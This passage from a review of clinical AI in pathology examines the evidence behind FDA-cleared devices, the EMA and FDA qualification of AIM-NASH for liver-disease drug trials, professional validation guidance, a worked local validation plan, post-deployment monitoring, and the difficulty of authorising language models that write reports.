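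Other reviews that searched differently found much more evidence. MedTech Dive describes an earlier review of 521 devices, of which 148 had prospective validation and 22 had randomised trials. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that 505 of 903 devices had some kind of clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. The 34 trials may not all belong together, because the researchers' own table classifies four as retrospective.

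The review's broader point probably still holds. Of the 34 trials, 28 used accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome, and nine enrolled fewer than 100 people. The paper doesn't report pathology separately, so it can't show whether pathology devices have better or worse evidence than other devices.

### AIM-NASH: a tool for drug trials

MASH, formerly called NASH, is a liver disease in which fat builds up and causes inflammation and scarring (fibrosis). Drug trials measure it by scoring biopsies for fat (0–3), inflammation in the liver's lobules (0–3), swollen or "ballooned" cells (0–2) and fibrosis (0–4). Pathologists often disagree on these scores, so trials commonly use a panel.

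PathAI's AIM-NASH produces all four scores. The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts it as an aid to a single central pathologist for choosing patients and measuring results in phase 2 and 3 trials. The FDA (2025) qualified it that December and says pathologists remain fully responsible for the final reading. Qualification means the authorities will accept evidence from the tool in later drug applications. It doesn't allow hospitals to use the tool on their patients, and PathAI states that it is not for diagnostic procedures.

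The pathologist first checks that the biopsy is good enough to score and looks for other disease, then accepts or rejects each of the four scores. A score counts as agreement if it is within one point of the pathologist's own. If it differs by two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score is used.

This rule is lenient. Ballooning has only three scores, so a pathologist can reject the tool's score for disagreement only if one score is 0 and the other is 2. Yet trials often count a one-stage fall in fibrosis as a success, so a one-point error could make a failed treatment look successful. The EMA notes that rejections have been negligible so far, but under this rule they would be rare even if the tool's scores were often one point out. The EMA advises drug companies to check whether a drug's effect changes when they use only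 the AI's scores for the rejected slides.

The main study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Two experts scored each biopsy, and a third settled disagreements. The study compared this reference standard with readings by individual pathologists and by pathologists using AIM-NASH. The table gives weighted kappas, and its last column shows the tool's agreement with itself when three sites scanned the same 150 cases.

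| Feature | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with AIM-NASH | Same score at different sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 85.6% |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 84.7% |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 91.2% |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 86.8% |

AIM-NASH clearly helped with inflammation and ballooning, which pathologists find hardest to score consistently. It made almost no difference for fat and fibrosis, but it still met the study's target, which allowed kappa to be up to 0.1 lower with AIM-NASH than without it.

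A comparison with individual readers is a fairly easy test for a tool that may replace a panel. In an additional analysis, PathAI compared AIM-NASH with the combined scores of several pathologists. The tool still met the 0.1 target, but it agreed with the reference slightly less than the combined scores did. The main argument for using it is therefore its consistency. It gave identical scores in five runs on the same images, while pairs of pathologists gave the same score only 45% to 70% of the time, depending on the feature.

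The tool was less consistent on new scans. The goal was to show agreement above 85%, but only ballooning achieved this with statistical confidence. All three sites used the same scanner model, the Aperio AT2, and the qualification covers no other scanner.

Evidence is also limited for the mildest disease. Under 1% of the biopsies in the main study had no inflammation, and under 1% had no fibrosis. Few such patients enter trials, but an effective drug would move patients towards these scores. PathAI's monitoring plan includes collecting more of these cases.

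AIM-NASH missed its target for marking ballooning. The software colours the areas it identifies as each feature, and three pathologists judged whether the colouring was adequate. For ballooning, the success rate was 87% with a lower limit of 83%, but the plan required a lower limit above 85%. One pathologist caused most of the shortfall by identifying ballooned cells that neither the other two nor the software recognised. The EMA accepted this explanation, partly because a pathologist reviews every slide.

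The qualification applies only to the locked version of the model. A major change may require a new qualification. The EMA has no procedure for approving smaller changes. Instead, each drug company has to document them in its own application.

### What the professional bodies recommend

In the US, the Digital Pathology Association's *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026) mainly advises laboratories to validate the scanner and the algorithm separately. Silberman explains in an interview, *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* (Allerton, 2026), that a scanner test covers colour, focus, resolution and compression, while an algorithm test compares the results with a clinical reference standard. If something goes wrong later, the laboratory can then tell whether the scanner or the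 algorithm is responsible.

Testing the scanner and the algorithm separately doesn't guarantee that they work together, because a scan that looks excellent to a pathologist can still differ from the images the network was trained on. The Association therefore recommends a concordance study, in which the laboratory scans the same slides on different scanners and runs the algorithm on each set of scans. This is much cheaper than repeating the whole validation for each scanner.

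A concordance study should compare individual results at the cutoffs the laboratory will use, because results can differ between scanners even when the AUCs are similar, as they did with EAGLE.

The Association also wants the evidence required of a program to increase with its risk. A program that highlights regions for a pathologist needs less evidence than one that reaches a diagnosis alone. Friends of Cancer Research's earlier white paper, *Supporting the Application of Computational Pathology in Oncology*, similarly distinguishes a program that screens patients before a confirmatory test from one whose result alone decides their treatment.

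The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, had no formal guideline on validating AI by the end of 2025. Albert (2025) reports that its AI committee planned to submit a guide for publication in 2026 and that a 2024 concept paper offered 15 recommendations. The College holds that laboratories need to fully validate even a tool with FDA authorisation. Its guideline for validating scanners calls for at least 60 cases and a gap of at least two weeks between a pathologist's glass and digital readings. If the two readings agree on fewer than 95% of cases, the laboratory should investigate.

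### A local validation, and how to plan one

The University of Texas Medical Branch tested Ibex Prostate, a program that rates each biopsy slide's probability of cancer as high, medium or low. Albert reports that the university used 318 slides from its own archive, including small cancers, unusual types and benign look-alikes. Of the 104 cancer slides, 91% got a high rating and the rest a medium one. Two of the 214 benign slides got a high rating.

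The department reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99%, but only the sensitivity counts medium ratings as positive. If only high ratings count, sensitivity falls to 91%. If medium ratings count too, the specificity is unknown, because the article doesn't say how many benign slides got a medium rating. Even though the program found all 104 cancers, its true miss rate could be nearly 3%. The hospital limits the risk by having pathologists read every slide, and it doesn't use the program's grading function because it hasn't validated it.

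A plan for a similar program might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and a laboratory should adjust them according to how much harm an error could cause.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | A second look at H&E prostate biopsies after the pathologist's reading, with no grading |
| Cancer slides | 236 from different patients, including 59 with very small cancers |
| Benign slides | 200, including inflammation and other look-alikes |
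| Routine slides | 300 in a row, with none removed for poor quality |
| Scanners | 60 slides scanned on every scanner in use |
| Reference standard | Two pathologists who haven't seen the AI's output, with antibody stains for doubtful cases |
| Acceptance limits | No more than one missed cancer and 30 flagged benign slides; no more than two of the 60 slides change category between scanners |
| Missing results | Count as errors, and the slide gets an ordinary reading |

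If a program misses only one of 236 cancers, a laboratory can conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 2%. Finding no misses in 149 cancers would support the same conclusion, but a good program with a true miss rate of 0.5% would fail this smaller test 53% of the time, compared with 33% for the larger one.

The small cancers need a separate result because pathologists are most likely to overlook them. Even if the program finds all 59 small cancers, its true miss rate for them could be as high as 5%.

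Leaving out slides with no result can make a tool look better than it is. When the EMA raised this issue about AIM-NASH, PathAI recalculated its results, giving the tool the worst possible value for each missing score and the pathologists the best. In the main study, the tool still met the 0.1 target on all four features.

If the program fails the test, the laboratory should look for the cause, correct it and test again on new slides. A correction that works only on the original slides would pass a second test on them.

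Geneva University Hospitals ran its program for finding *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, as a test version from April 2024 and processed about 6,000 slides before full clinical use began in March 2025. *A Guide for the Deployment, Validation, and Accreditation of Clinical Digital Pathology* also recommends timing pathologists before development of the tool begins, because working on it may change how they read slides. An outside auditor later accredits the laboratory's whole process, including its use of the software, but doesn't usually certify the software itself.

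### Checks after the program goes live

A program that passes can still get worse later. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices in which 6% had recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

If a hospital's new records system uses a different data format, almost every case may go wrong at once, which is obvious. The effects of a new batch of stain or a gradual change in the patient population are harder to notice. Each type of control detects some of these changes and misses others.

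| Control | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The same image file | A change in the model, software or settings | Changes in scanning and staining |
| The same glass slide, scanned again | Changes in the scanner as well | Changes in staining |
| A new section from a stored tissue block, stained and scanned | Changes in staining as well | Changes in the patients |
| A sample of recent cases, read without the AI | Changes in the patients as well | Small changes, unless the sample is large |

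The stain on glass slides fades with age. The EMA's opinion on AIM-NASH mentions trial slides that were several years old, which may explain why fibrosis scores from that trial were less reproducible. A laboratory that relies on one control slide could therefore mistake fading of that slide for a scanner fault.

Staff at the University of Pittsburgh run daily controls on a program that measures antibody stains. Every month they also compare the current output of this and other programs with the original output, and they aim to check performance against known answers at least every six months. Albert notes that the university had to write these procedures itself because no formal guideline existed. There is no agreement yet on how often to run such checks.

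Counting how many slides the program flags each month is easy, but it detects only large changes. Suppose a laboratory has 400 biopsy slides a month, of which 60 contain cancer, and the program usually flags 80 of them. If its sensitivity falls from 95% to 85%, it will flag about 74. Chance alone can easily move the monthly total by 15 in either direction, so the laboratory would not notice the drop. Comparing the flags with the final diagnoses is much better, provided that pathologists reach those diagnoses before they see the AI's output.

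The same table helps a laboratory decide what to repeat after a planned change. For a new scanner, the laboratory can rescan the validation slides and count how many change category. For a new stain, it has to cut new sections, because the old slides carry the old stain. A new model needs the full validation, including some cases its developers have never seen.

Staff can also stop using a program properly even when its accuracy has not changed. At Emory University, doctors largely ignored a program that warned of bleeding in the brain, because it kept flagging patients who had just had brain surgery. Monitoring should therefore track how often pathologists open the AI's output and how often they overrule it.

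### Why language models are hard to authorise

AIM-NASH gives four scores on short scales, so its developer, PathAI, could define every possible answer and a test for each. PathAI also recorded the exact software versions, so it can recreate the tested system. A language model that writes pathology reports has neither a definable set of answers nor a record of the exact software versions needed to recreate the tested system.

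The intended use of a program that generates free text is hard to limit because the text can contain almost any claim. A regulator might authorise a program to describe prostate cancer on H&E, but the same program could comment on a protein that H&E doesn't show. The company can instruct the program not to do this, but the company then has to prove that the instruction works on cases nobody anticipated.

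The model may also change without the laboratory's knowledge, because many language models run on the provider's computers and the provider can update or withdraw a version. A fixed version can still give different answers to the same request, and an agent that writes new code for every slide is even harder to validate.

A predetermined change control plan would help only if the company could define a pass mark for the new version. Defining one is straightforward for a tumour percentage but much harder for a report, since the REG 2025 score barely changed when the tumour volume was wrong. A new version could also score higher on average and still introduce a rare, dangerous error.

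Developers can reduce the problem by separating the measurements from the text. In a system like LUCAID, a company could seek authorisation for each measuring module, with its own intended use and limits. The language model would then only copy the results into a fixed form, with "unknown" as an option, and software could check that every number matches its source. If the model also interprets the results, the company has to validate those interpretations and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.
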